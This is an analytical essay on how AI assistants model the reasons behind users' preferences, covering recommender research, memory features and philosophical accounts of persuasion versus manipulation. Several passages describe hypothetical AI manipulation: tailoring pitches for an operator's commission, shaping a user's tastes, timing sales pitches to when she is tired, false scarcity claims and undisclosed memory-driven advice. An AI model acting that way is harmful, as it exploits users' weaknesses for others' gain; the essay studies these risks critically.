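# Personalisation and persuasion in AI systems that model why people like things

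## The question and its terms

Personalisation is any adaptation of a system's output to one person. Online shops, music services and conversational AI assistants all personalise, using records of what each person likes. Some of them also record why. Knowing the reasons helps a system find things a person will enjoy, including things unlike anything they have tried. A record of reasons also shows which arguments would persuade the person, and what someone would have to change to alter the person's tastes. Philosophers, engineers, companies and lawmakers have all tried to distinguish serving a taste from influencing or creating one, but it is not obvious that any of them has found a reliable way to do so.

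Ines, an invented reader, works nights and has an AI assistant that suggests books. The assistant has noted that she likes crime novels because a solved ending calms her after her shifts.

### What is in the note

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another at a given time. Ines shows a preference when she comes home at seven on a Tuesday morning and picks a detective story over a literary novel with an open ending. On her day off, she may rank the two books the other way. A taste is a lasting pattern of preferences in a matter where no option is simply correct, such as music, food or clothes. Ines has a taste for crime fiction, which she keeps coming back to over months. Her choice of a blood-pressure drug would not be a matter of taste, because a doctor could tell her that she had picked wrongly.

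The part of the note after "because" gives the reason for Ines's preference, which is a feature, purpose or value without which the preference would change. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates this with coffee. One person may prefer coffee for the taste and another for the caffeine, and they behave identically until somebody offers them decaf. Ines's reason combines a feature of books (the ending solves the crime) with a purpose (calm after a night shift). If she moved to day work, she would no longer have that purpose, and her liking for solved endings might weaken.

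An assistant given only the preference would offer her more crime novels, including some in which the murderer walks free and nobody learns why. Given the reason as well, it can leave those out and also suggest a comedy of manners in which every misunderstanding clears up by the last chapter. This is the usual argument for building such models, and it is a good one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites gains of 15 to 30% over non-personalised baselines on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. Those gains come from personalisation in general, however, and do not measure how much recorded reasons contribute.

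A user model is whatever a system stores or computes about one person in order to predict or adapt to that person. Ines's user model contains the note, her reading history and any numbers the assistant derives from them. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, sorted user models by whether they describe a typical user or an individual, whether the user wrote them or the system inferred them from behaviour, and whether they hold short-term or long-term information. The note on Ines describes an individual and holds long-term information. She might have written it herself, but more likely the assistant inferred it, using methods that can introduce their own errors.

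The main change since 1979 is in how much a system can remember and infer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Concepts in AI Governance* ties the privacy and consent problems of conversational AI to this growth in memory and inference. It also distinguishes personalisation from personality, meaning human-like traits such as warmth or humour that a chatbot can show to every user. Personality alone can bring risks of manipulation and emotional dependency, so a system can influence Ines without a user model, but a user model makes the influence specific to her.

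Persuasion is an attempt to move a person's belief, attitude or choice towards a position, and it can be legitimate. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, uses Daniel O'Keefe's narrower definition, on which persuasion is intentional and successful, happens through communication, and leaves the other person some freedom. The success condition matters little for Ines, since a pitch that fails to persuade her raises much the same questions as one that succeeds. Intention matters more, because software can shift what she reads without anyone intending it, and on O'Keefe's definition that would be a change in her attitudes but not persuasion.

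Rational persuasion has an even stricter definition. In the version by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas that McKenna discusses, one party gets another to adopt an attitude solely by giving reasons for it, and intends this whole process. The other party must adopt the attitude because of those reasons. If the assistant tells Ines that the detective explains everything in the final chapter, and she takes the book for that reason, this counts as rational persuasion, provided that an assistant, or the company behind it, can have the required intentions.

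Manipulation is wrongful influence that is neither honest persuasion nor force. Suppose the assistant waits until Ines is exhausted and then tells her, falsely, that a novel is about to go out of print. Most people would call that manipulation, but theorists disagree about what makes manipulation wrongful, and therefore about which less blatant cases count.

### Three uses of the same note

Selection means using the user model to choose which item to offer, while describing the item plainly and taking the user's taste as given. For example, if a user likes mysteries that are solved by the end, the assistant finds one and describes it as it would to anyone. Selection is the simplest form of personalisation, which also includes changes such as giving a user shorter answers at seven in the morning.

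In a tailored argument, someone has already decided which book Ines should take, perhaps because its publisher pays a higher commission. The assistant uses the note to decide how to present that book. Because the note mentions her night shifts, the assistant emphasises the ending and mentions the unreliable narrator only briefly.

Preference shaping is acting in a way that makes a person's later preferences different from what they would otherwise have been, whether or not anyone intends it. The assistant could offer Ines slightly less tidy novels each month until she seeks out the open endings that once kept her awake. It might do this to benefit the publisher, or because Ines, like many people, wishes she enjoyed more demanding books and asked for help. A second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences, including how they may change. Because people have such preferences,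 preference shaping can't be treated as a synonym for abuse.

Rich's own system, a program called Grundy that recommended novels, already combined selection with tailored argument. It compared candidate books with its profile of the reader, trait by trait, and picked the best match. Then it used the profile again to decide which of the book's many features to mention. In the dialogue that Rich printed, Grundy describes Thomas Pynchon's *The Crying of Lot 49* to a reader called John as humorous and mildly philosophical, with almost no romance, and he agrees that it sounds good. Grundy might have mentioned other features of the same novel to another reader. This looks harmless, since a good librarian does the same and Grundy had no stake in which book John took home. Tailoring the description to the reader makes a recommendation pleasant to read, but it would also be useful to a salesman.

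*Selecting Effective Means to Any End* (Kaptein and Eckles, 2010) draws a related distinction between adapting ends and adapting means. A music recommender adapts the end by choosing which song to offer. Persuasion profiling adapts the means by learning which influence strategies work on a given person, and the system can then use those strategies for whatever end its operator has. *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion* (Kaptein and Eckles, 2012) reports experiments that exposed people repeatedly to influence strategies. The effects varied so much between individuals that the estimated effect of a strategy was negative for many participants. Persuasion profiles are therefore valuable to a seller, because using the same strategy on every customer will put some of them off.

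In their earlier paper, Kaptein and Eckles gave two grounds for treating persuasion profiles as a separate ethical problem. A profile learned in one setting can work in an unexpected one, and the system generally does worse if it discloses that it is adapting. Ines's note doesn't fit neatly on either side. It guides the choice of an end, since it concerns books, but the knowledge that tidy resolutions calm her after work could also help someone sell her a puzzle subscription or, conceivably, a fixed-rate mortgage. The note seems to raise less concern about disclosure, since the assistant loses nothing by telling her that it chose a book because the ending explains everything.

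### A worked example

A small model makes the differences exact. Let the chance that Ines accepts a book depend on a score, which adds up her reasons, each multiplied by how far the book satisfies it:

score = (weight on resolution × the book's resolution) + (weight on novelty × the book's novelty)

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The weights stand for how much each reason matters to her. The features run from 0 to 1 and describe the book *as she sees it*, which may differ from how it is. The second line is the logistic function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A score of zero gives 0.5, and higher scores bring the chance closer to 1 by smaller and smaller steps. All the figures below are invented, but applied decision theorists routinely treat an option as a bundle of properties, an approach called multi-attribute utility theory.

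In this example, Ines puts a weight of 2 on resolution and 0.5 on novelty. Book A is a conventional detective story with resolution 1 and novelty 0. It scores 2.0, and she would accept it with probability 0.88. Book B is an experimental mystery with resolution 0.2 and novelty 1. It scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and she would accept it with probability 0.71. An assistant that is selecting would offer her Book A.

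Suppose the operator wants to sell copies of Book B. The assistant can describe the book so that Ines comes to see its resolution as 0.6, or it can influence Ines until novelty matters to her four times as much as before.

| Case | Weights (resolution, novelty) | Features as she sees them | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book A | 2, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Book B | 2, 0.5 | 0.2, 1 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
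| Book B after a pitch about its ending | 2, 0.5 | 0.6, 1 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Book B after her weight on novelty rises | 2, 2 | 0.2, 1 | 2.4 | 0.92 |

From the weights, the assistant can work out which change in Ines's perception of Book B would raise its score most. Raising perceived resolution by 0.4 adds 0.8 to the score, because her weight on resolution is 2. The same rise in perceived novelty, if Book B had room for it, would add only 0.2. An assistant that uses these numbers to choose Book A for her could use the same numbers to write a sales pitch for Book B, so the model has no separate "persuasion" part that an engineer could delete.

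The pitch and the changed weight also differ in their lasting effects. After the pitch, Book A still outscores Book B by 2.0 to 1.7, and Ines would still choose it if she saw the two together. The pitch would have to raise perceived resolution above 0.75 to reverse that. After the change of weight, Book B scores higher, and the change affects other books too. A third book with no resolution and full novelty would have had a chance of 0.62 under her old weights. It now has a chance of 0.88, equal to the highest the detective story had.

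### What anyone can check

The pitch describes the book, so anyone can check it by reading the book. If the last chapter of Book B explains most of the crime, Ines had underrated the book and the pitch corrected her. If the chapter explains very little, the pitch misled her, and she will find that out by reading to the end.

A changed weight cannot be checked against a fact of this kind. Readers could argue about how much resolution Book B contains and roughly agree, but nothing in any book makes 0.5 or 2 the correct importance of novelty to Ines. We can ask whether she would welcome the change or how it came about, but these are questions about Ines. Recasting the change as a prediction, such as "you would enjoy stranger books if you tried them", does not help much. She can test that by trying some, but trying them may itself raise the weight.

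The contrast needs two qualifications. The first is that a pitch can pass every check and still mislead. McKenna describes a historian who states only facts, in a neutral tone, but selects only those that flatter his favourite figure. An assistant would do the same if it mentioned Book B's one solved subplot and left out the unsolved murder. Checkable claims help Ines catch a lie, but they help her much less in noticing an omission.

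The other qualification is more awkward because it concerns sentences that are true and complete. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) models a person's preferences as depending only on "motivationally salient" properties, the ones the person focuses on when forming the preference. A stable weighing relation ranks combinations of those properties. Preferences change when properties become salient or stop being salient.

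Dietrich and List give the example of someone choosing between cakes who weighs health above sweetness. While only sweetness is salient, this person prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that is not sweet. Once health becomes salient too, the preference reverses. The person may have known all along which cake was healthy, and has learned nothing new about either. Dietrich and List also mention someone who, after suffering from gallstones, starts choosing food by whether it is healthy and stops caring whether it tastes rich.

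Dietrich and List accept that some of these changes are really changes of information, with a deeper and more detailed set of preferences staying fixed underneath. They reject the view, which an economist might hold, that all of them are. That view would require the person to have assigned a probability in advance to every relevant outcome, which rules out having been unaware of one. It would also make people consistent over time, whereas people do things like lock away biscuits to stop themselves eating them later. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2009) had already argued that standard rational choice theory leaves out preference change that comes from experience or psychological change.

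A true remark about a feature can therefore change one of Ines's weights. She already sees Book B's novelty as 1. If the assistant correctly observes that nobody has written a mystery quite like it, she learns nothing new, but novelty may start to count for more. In Dietrich and List's terms, her underlying weighing of properties has stayed the same, but she is now considering a different set of them. In the arithmetic above, this appears as a higher weight. Features and weights are still distinct quantities, but the assistant's sentences can't be divided into those that affect only features and those that affect only weights.

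Some old evidence suggests that weights are harder to change than beliefs. In 1975 the consumer researcher Richard Lutz tested both strategies and found considerable potential in changing which attributes consumers believed a brand had. He was less certain that changing how much they valued those attributes would work. His tests concerned brands, so we can learn little from them about a system that talks to the same person every day for a year.

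### Why the three uses run together

The worked example holds Ines's weights fixed while the assistant selects stories, but selection also changes real tastes. After thirty tidy detective stories in a row, she may expect every novel to be tidy, or she may be sick of tidiness. Either way, honest selection has changed what she likes. Gârbacea notes that preferences develop through experience, reflection and exposure to new ideas, and worries that a system which satisfies current preferences too well removes the friction that would have led people to revise them. On that view, an assistant that always finds Ines the right detective story also shapes her, by keeping her tastes as they are.

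Avoiding personalisation does not solve this problem. Gârbacea argues that a model trained on averaged preferences also influences people, by pulling everyone towards the same norms. She calls this a form of manipulation, which stretches the word, since it is hard to say that someone wrongs Ines by showing her the same bestseller list as everybody else. But Gârbacea seems right that the influence exists, because a bestseller list would also change Ines's taste, though in a different direction.

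We can only say how far the assistant has shaped Ines's preferences if we have a baseline, meaning how they would have changed without it. Nobody can observe that baseline, because Ines has the assistant. Her taste might have drifted towards stranger books anyway.

The three uses are distinct, though they can overlap. Selection means choosing which item to offer, with a plain description, while tailored argument means choosing how to describe an item that is already settled. Preference shaping refers to an effect on the person, so any single recommendation can count as both selection and shaping. A system can also choose its actions in order to shape preferences, in which case shaping differs from selection in what the system optimises. An assistant that picks tonight's book by how well it fits Ines's present weights gains nothing by changing them. An assistant that picks a year's reading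 to maximise her total satisfaction might do best by making her easier to please. An objective has what theorists call an influence incentive when every policy that maximises it changes the person's preferences from the baseline.

Either assistant could leave Ines with the same weights at the end of the year, so someone who compared only her tastes in January and December could not tell which one she had used.

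Some designers aim for this overlap. In *Influencing Individually*, Berkovsky, Freyne and Oinas-Kukkonen (2012) proposed combining personalised systems, which take account of a user's interests and preferences, with persuasive systems, which try to modify attitudes, intentions or behaviour. They expected the combination to increase influence significantly. They thought persuasive messages would work better if they took account of the user's susceptibility, and that recommenders and similar services could increase user satisfaction and revenue by adopting persuasive techniques. *Adaptivity and personalization in persuasive technologies* (Berkovsky, Kaptein and Zancanaro, 2016) made the case again, and listed both healthier living and buying things among the purposes of persuasive technologies.

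Harri Oinas-Kukkonen has since argued, in Aalto EE's article on persuasive technology, *The Desire Factory*, that persuasion requires the user to be aware of the attempt: "If it is not transparent, it should be called something else." This is hard to reconcile with Kaptein and Eckles's claim that persuasion profiles generally work less well once the system discloses them. If they are right, a company that built the fused system and met his condition would lose part of the extra influence it built the system to gain.

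## How AI systems infer the reasons behind a preference

The note on Ines gives her reason for liking crime novels. Most systems that recommend books don't record reasons, and many of them work well. Collaborative filtering predicts what one person will like from many people's ratings, assuming that people who agreed in the past will keep agreeing. In matrix factorisation, a classical version of the method, the system stores a short list of numbers (a vector) for each person and each item. It predicts a person's rating of an item by multiplying their two vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

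Suppose Ines's vector is (2, 1) and a detective story's vector is (1.5, 1). The predicted rating is (2 × 1.5) + (1 × 1) = 4 stars. This is similar to the score in the earlier worked example, but here nobody has decided what the entries stand for. The software starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until the predicted ratings are close to the ratings it already has. An engineer might later notice that books with a high first entry are mostly crime novels, and interpret that entry as standing for crime fiction.

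We also cannot confirm from ratings alone that a particular entry measures Ines's liking for solved endings. If we rotate every vector in the system by a quarter turn, Ines's becomes (−1, 2), the book's becomes (−1, 1.5), and their product is still 4. Every other prediction stays the same too, although the first entry now means something different.

AI assistants can also use numerical profiles. In *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Sampson and Bogen (2025) describe user modelling that compresses a person's behaviour into "a complex string of numbers". They point out that it can be hard to tell which characteristics such a profile has captured, let alone show them to the user.

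### Writing the user model in words

Other systems describe the person in ordinary language and give the description to a language model along with each request. Ines could read such a description, and a company could pass it from one language model to another without retraining either. In *POPI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a system and trained it to write better descriptions.

POPI starts from user signals, such as a persona, past conversations, or a few pairs of responses labelled with the one the user preferred. One language model, the inference model, reads these signals and writes a short summary of the user's preferences. A second, the generator, writes the answer from the summary and the user's new request. All users share both models, so only the summary is specific to each user.

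To train the inference model, Chen and colleagues use requests for which they already know which of two responses the user preferred. They measure how much more probable each response becomes when the generator has the summary, compared with a fixed reference model that lacks it. In simplified notation:

margin = (gain in log-probability of the preferred response) − (gain in log-probability of the rejected response)

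loss = −log σ(β × margin)

Here σ is the logistic function from the earlier example, and β is a constant that scales the margin. A useless summary changes neither response's log-probability, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If a summary raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 3 and lowers that of the rejected one by 1, the margin is 4. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.51.

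For each set of signals, the inference model writes eight candidate summaries, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with lower losses more likely in future. A penalty for drifting far from the model's original way of writing helps keep the summaries readable. The generator stays fixed during this training, but developers can fine-tune it afterwards on the finished summaries.

The training made a clear difference on ELIX, a benchmark that asks for scientific explanations at five educational levels. The summaries were about 53 tokens (words or parts of words) long, compared with 3,175 for the raw signals. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred answers based on the summaries to unpersonalised ones 64% of the time, but only 49% of the time when the prompt contained the raw signals instead. Chen and colleagues also told the untrained inference model to keep its summaries short, and this brought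 no improvement, so the gain must have come from the content of the trained summaries. The summaries also helped commercial models that were not used in the training. Results were weaker on a role-playing benchmark, where other models using the summaries won only about 53% of comparisons on average.

For one test user, whose hidden persona was a child, the summary included an instruction to use "child-centric language and simple definitions". This instruction is good and comes close to giving the reason for the user's preference. But the training rewards a summary only for helping to predict choices. Two summaries that lead the generator to favour the same responses earn the same reward, even if they give different reasons and one of those reasons is false.

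### Several reasons for the same choices

A correlation between solved endings and Ines's choices means that the two have tended to occur together. Calling the solved ending her reason is a stronger claim about what she would choose if the ending changed and the rest of the book stayed the same. Similarly, a café's sales records alone would not show which of Schwarz's two coffee drinkers wanted the caffeine.

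Suppose that every detective story Ines has finished had a solved ending and short chapters, and every literary novel she abandoned had neither. She may care about the endings, or she may be too tired after work for long chapters. Using the same logistic model as before, with invented weights, we can work out what each explanation predicts:

| Supposed reason | Weights (solved ending, short chapters) | Chance for her usual detective stories | Chance for a solved mystery with long chapters | Chance for an unsolved mystery with short chapters |
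|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved ending | 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Short chapters | 0, 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Both equally | 1, 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

All three explanations fit her history equally well. A thousand more books of the usual kind would not distinguish them, because the two features would still occur together. The assistant needs data on how she responds to a book that has one feature but not the other.

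Even then, one book provides little evidence. If the assistant considers the first two explanations equally likely and Ines accepts a solved mystery with long chapters, the probability that she cares about endings rises only to 64%, because she might have accepted the book anyway. The assistant would need several such tests, but an assistant that is good at choosing books has little reason to run them. Its safest recommendation is always another book with both features, which she accepts with probability 0.88 under either explanation, so it can keep recommending books she likes for years without learning why she likes them.

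Purposes are harder to identify than features. Suppose the tests indicate that Ines likes solved endings. She might like them because they calm her or because she enjoys having guessed the murderer, and she would choose the same books either way. If she moved to day work, the two purposes would lead her to different choices. Until then, her choices may never show which purpose she has, although an advertiser would write quite different copy for each.

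The assistant could ask the reader for her reasons. Asking would often be quicker than experimenting, and it can reveal circumstances that no reading history contains. Her answer is evidence about the reason but could be mistaken, since people do not always know why they like things.

### Looking for preferences inside the model

Some researchers look for a user's preferences inside the language model itself. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, which are small components that control how a model draws on earlier words when it predicts the next one. In *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, they claim that a small number of these heads, which they call preference heads, carry a user's preferences about style and topic.

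The researchers give the model a user's profile and a task, such as writing a headline for an article, and measure how probable the model makes the reference headline for that user. They then disable one head and measure again. If the reference headline becomes less probable, the head was contributing to it. The average drop over many examples is the head's Preference Contribution Score, and the heads with the highest scores count as preference heads.

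Zhang and colleagues used these heads to strengthen personalisation. At each word, their method runs the model with and without the preference heads, then exaggerates the difference in its predictions. They tested it on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with mixed results. In 100 headline comparisons, human annotators thought the method's headline matched the user's profile better in 40 cases and a rival method's did in 34. On scholarly titles, the method came last of the four compared for all three models, which does not fit well with the paper's claim of consistent gains.

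Disabling a head is an intervention, so it gives better evidence of cause than observing that the head is active when the model writes in a user's style. A head useful for writing any headline would also get a high score, but it should rank highly for every user, and the highest-scoring heads hardly overlapped between users.

Even if the researchers are right about the heads, the experiment intervenes only on the model, not on the user. It could identify which components make the model write in Ines's style, but it would identify the same ones whether she liked solved endings because they calmed her or because she enjoyed guessing. It therefore doesn't help us choose between the explanations in the table.

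### How accurate the inferences are

Researchers need to know the right answer to score an inferred preference, so they usually simulate the users. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 756 conversation histories in which a simulated user's preferences depend on context. In one example, a researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when she is writing with Dr. Chen, who has disagreed with her before, and on computational methods when she is writing with Dr. Park, who favours them. The co-author is close to a reason in the sense used here, because a different co-author would reverse the preference.

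Each history contains eight earlier conversations in which the user hints at a preference by complaining about the assistant's drafts. The model under test then receives a new request and must state which preference applies. GPT-4o grades the answer by breaking the true and inferred preferences into separate points and comparing them. Precision is the share of inferred points that are correct, and recall is the share of true points that the model found. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

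Kim and colleagues published results for ten models in August 2025. They also tested the models with only the earlier conversations that shared the preference behind the new request.

| Model | F1 with all eight conversations (%) | F1 with relevant conversations only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 49.2 | 71.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.6 | 71.0 |
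| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 44.4 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 65.8 |
| o3-mini | 39.5 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 37.9 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36.2 | 66.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.6 | 52.5 |

No model reached 60%, and only one passed 50%. Removing the irrelevant conversations raised scores by 18 to 30 points, so much of the difficulty lay in working out which past conversations mattered. The researchers read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86% applied a preference from the wrong context. Llama 3.1 405B more often restated what the request already made obvious. Acting on a preference was much easier than inferring it. When given the true preference, every model averaged more than 7 out of 10 for satisfying it, and most scored above 9.

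An assistant that made the same kind of mistake as DeepSeek-R1 would offer Ines a soothing detective story on her day off, when she may prefer the literary novel.

The models in CUPID had to work from past conversations and could not ask questions. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025), models could question simulated users, who had up to three hidden preferences and answered truthfully but volunteered nothing. In the question-answering task, the model could ask ten questions and succeeded only if its final answer satisfied every hidden preference. The four models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, all small and now old.

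Tsaknakis and colleagues report overall success rates of 32% to 98%, though some of their results are lower. With three hidden preferences, all the models succeeded about 90% of the time on questions about medical care, but only 20 to 50% of the time on shopping. This is probably because anyone giving medical advice knows to ask about allergies and medication, while there is no standard list of questions about taste. If so, inference is least reliable on matters of taste, where recorded reasons would be most useful to a recommender.

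The order of the questions also mattered. One simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini discovered this by asking about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5 7B asked about regions, local dishes and festivals first, and only discovered it with its fifth question. In a separate task on summarising texts, the researchers let users comment on drafts instead of only answering questions. Success rates rose from 64–80% to 80–100%, depending on the model and the type of text.

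Both benchmarks simplify the problem by using simulated users whose preferences were written down in advance, so a correct answer exists. Ines has no such list, and her reasons may be vaguer than any sentence an assistant could write about them.

Newer models probably do better. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT's memory, in which "preference adherence" rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026 and factual recall from 67.9% to 82.8%. OpenAI was measuring its own product, and its figures cannot be compared directly with the benchmark scores. Adhering to a preference is also easier than inferring the reason for it, since an assistant can follow Ines's preference for solved endings without knowing why she has it.

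### What the assistants store

ChatGPT originally kept a list of saved memories. According to OpenAI, the system wrote these during conversations, relying on strong cues such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 the company added a process it calls "dreaming", which goes through the user's chat history in the background and curates memories automatically. As a result, the information ChatGPT keeps about a person is no longer all in one place. A remembered detail may appear in a memory summary, saved memories, old chats, uploaded files or connected apps, according to OpenAI's help pages.

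Google's Gemini draws on an even wider range of records. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced an optional feature that connects the assistant to a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. A person's emails and photographs usually far exceed the million tokens the model can read at once. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes Google's solution, "context packing", in which the system searches the records for relevant items and puts them in the model's working memory.

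If someone asks for restaurants near their hotel, Gemini can look up their hotel booking, flight arrival time and past restaurant reservations, and infer from the reservations what they enjoy. Part of the user model may therefore exist only while Gemini is writing its answer. Unlike Ines's note, an inference like this may leave no sentence that somebody could read and correct.

Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot also have memory features, according to Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*. The details differ, but each assistant stores what users tell it and uses this to shape later responses. Sampson and Bogen note that Anthropic also invites users to write down preferences for Claude to consider.

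In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence about what such a memory contains. They recruited 80 ChatGPT users, who obtained their own records through their right of access under European data protection law and donated them. The records of 65 users contained saved memories, 2,050 in total.

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that users "have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". But Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some indirect ones, but hardly enough to change the overall finding. They also quote other OpenAI documentation that tells users ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

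About 52% of the memories contained psychological information, such as emotions, beliefs or intentions. GPT-4o classified the memories, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample. Desires, which included preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of these psychological memories, or roughly 38% of all memories. One memory recorded a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. An assistant could use memories like these to infer someone's reasons, although the study did not count reasons separately.

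Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories are grounded in what users said. This figure measures the overlap between the words of a memory and the words of the user's whole history, and that history included earlier memories that ChatGPT had written. The overlap with only the user's messages in the same conversation was 63%. Shared words are also weak evidence that a memory is true, because a false sentence about someone can consist entirely of words they have used.

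In a second, more informative check, the researchers asked GPT-4o to judge whether each memory followed from the record. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Most of the memories therefore repeat what people said, and the rest are more relevant to this topic. One man asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT reasonably inferred a purpose, recording that he wanted to improve his energy by adjusting his diet. Another user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana." The user may well like Nirvana, but could also have been making a playlist for somebody else.

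### What a wrong reason costs

Woodward, of Google, gives a hypothetical example of the same mistake. A user appears in hundreds of photographs taken at a golf course, so Gemini might assume that they love golf. In fact, the user dislikes golf and goes because their son, whom they love, is there.

Gemini may infer from photographs taken at a golf course that a parent likes golf, when the parent goes there because of their son. Either way, the parent will probably be at the course next Saturday, and a reminder to bring a raincoat would be useful. The mistake matters when Gemini suggests a golfing holiday for the parent alone, or when the son takes up swimming instead. More photographs from the course would only make the wrong explanation look more certain.

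Venkatachary lists several similar failures. Gemini might suggest more concerts based on a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user bought for a brother's birthday. It might recommend the sequel to a book that the user bought and returned the next day. It can also apply a correct preference too widely, as when a user who likes coffee shops asks for an itinerary for Australia and gets one built around them. Users can correct such errors, but Venkatachary concedes that the system sometimes misses the correction and suggests a steakhouse again a week later.

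The golfing holiday at least looks wrong to the person who receives it. The Hindustan Times article describes cases that are harder to notice. A parent asks a chatbot about a child's ADHD symptoms, and weeks later gets productivity advice meant for someone with attention difficulties. Another user mentions being worried about money and later asks for career advice. The chatbot steers them towards higher-paying jobs over ones that might suit them better, without disclosing which memory it used. The advice seems plausible, so the user has no reason to question it.

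Getting the reason wrong also makes it harder to persuade someone. If Ines reads detective stories for their short chapters, a pitch about the ending of Book B will do little to sell her the book.

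## Tests for telling persuasion from manipulation

An assistant that correctly identifies why Ines likes something can use that reason to persuade her honestly or to manipulate her. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling the two apart. Under nearly all of them, a false warning that a novel is about to go out of print counts as manipulation, but for different reasons. It may count because the assistant hid what it was doing, got around her judgement, left her with a mistaken belief, or took no interest in whether she had a good reason to buy. In less blatant cases, only some of these descriptions apply, and the verdict depends on which of them we think matters.

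### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. It counts an influence as covert if the person isn't aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The idea is that someone who notices an attempt to influence her can discount the advice or ask somebody else, but an attempt she doesn't notice affects her decision without her having examined it.

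Suppose the assistant has learned that Ines agrees to almost anything at seven in the morning, and saves its sales pitches for that hour. Each pitch may be completely accurate, but she does not know why it arrives then, and the timing works because she is too tired to think. This looks like manipulation, and it fits the definition.

One difficulty is that people understand very little of the software they use. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that someone may not know how an AI system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is running. They find it unclear which kinds of ignorance should count. A reasonable answer is that people don't need to know the details as long as their ordinary assumptions hold. Ines could not explain a ranking algorithm, but if she correctly assumes that it looks for books she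 will like, nobody has hidden anything important from her.

Open influence is a bigger problem for the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people commonly call all three manipulative. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, repeats an example from Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip. In his own digital example, Zaire works in online marketing and knows exactly how behavioural targeting works. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She recognises that they are targeted and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her settled view that she won't have children.

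Defenders of the definition can reply that these are cases of something else. Carroll and colleagues argue that a person who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it, and coerced if they do not. This distinction works quite well for the daughter, who may have concluded that her parents' worry is a good reason to stay at home. Zaire's case fits it badly, because she has not assented to anything and "coercion" is a strange word for an advert she could scroll past.

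Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. Suppose a car salesman tells a buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in the more expensive model. If the buyer sees through this, no manipulation took place under the definition, although the salesman did the same thing to buyers who fell for it. Klenk worries that policymakers who accept the definition will teach the public to be vigilant instead of restraining the manipulators. This objection seems weaker than the counterexamples, because we can still criticise the salesman for trying to manipulate the buyer.

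Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, report that Claire Benn and Seth Lazar do not think manipulation has to be hidden, and agree with them. On this view, a system can manipulate people who know what it is doing and how it works. A company that discloses what its assistant does may therefore still be manipulating people, whereas disclosure would rule this out if manipulation had to be covert. Kaptein and Eckles's claim that persuasion profiles work less well once disclosed suggests that secrecy often helps manipulators, but not that manipulation requires it.

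### Getting around a person's reason

People often describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, which, taken literally, leaves out most of what we ordinarily call manipulation. The daughter who cancels her trip, for example, has thought about it a good deal. Hypnosis and subliminal advertising would clearly fit the description if they worked as well as popular accounts suggest, but they almost certainly don't.

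We could instead count every non-rational influence as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die, though both statements convey the same fact. A surgeon who exploits this seems to be doing something questionable. But the wider definition also covers graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, appeals to imagine yourself in another person's place, and dressing up for a job interview. We could exempt appropriate appeals to emotion, but deciding which ones are appropriate is close to the original question.

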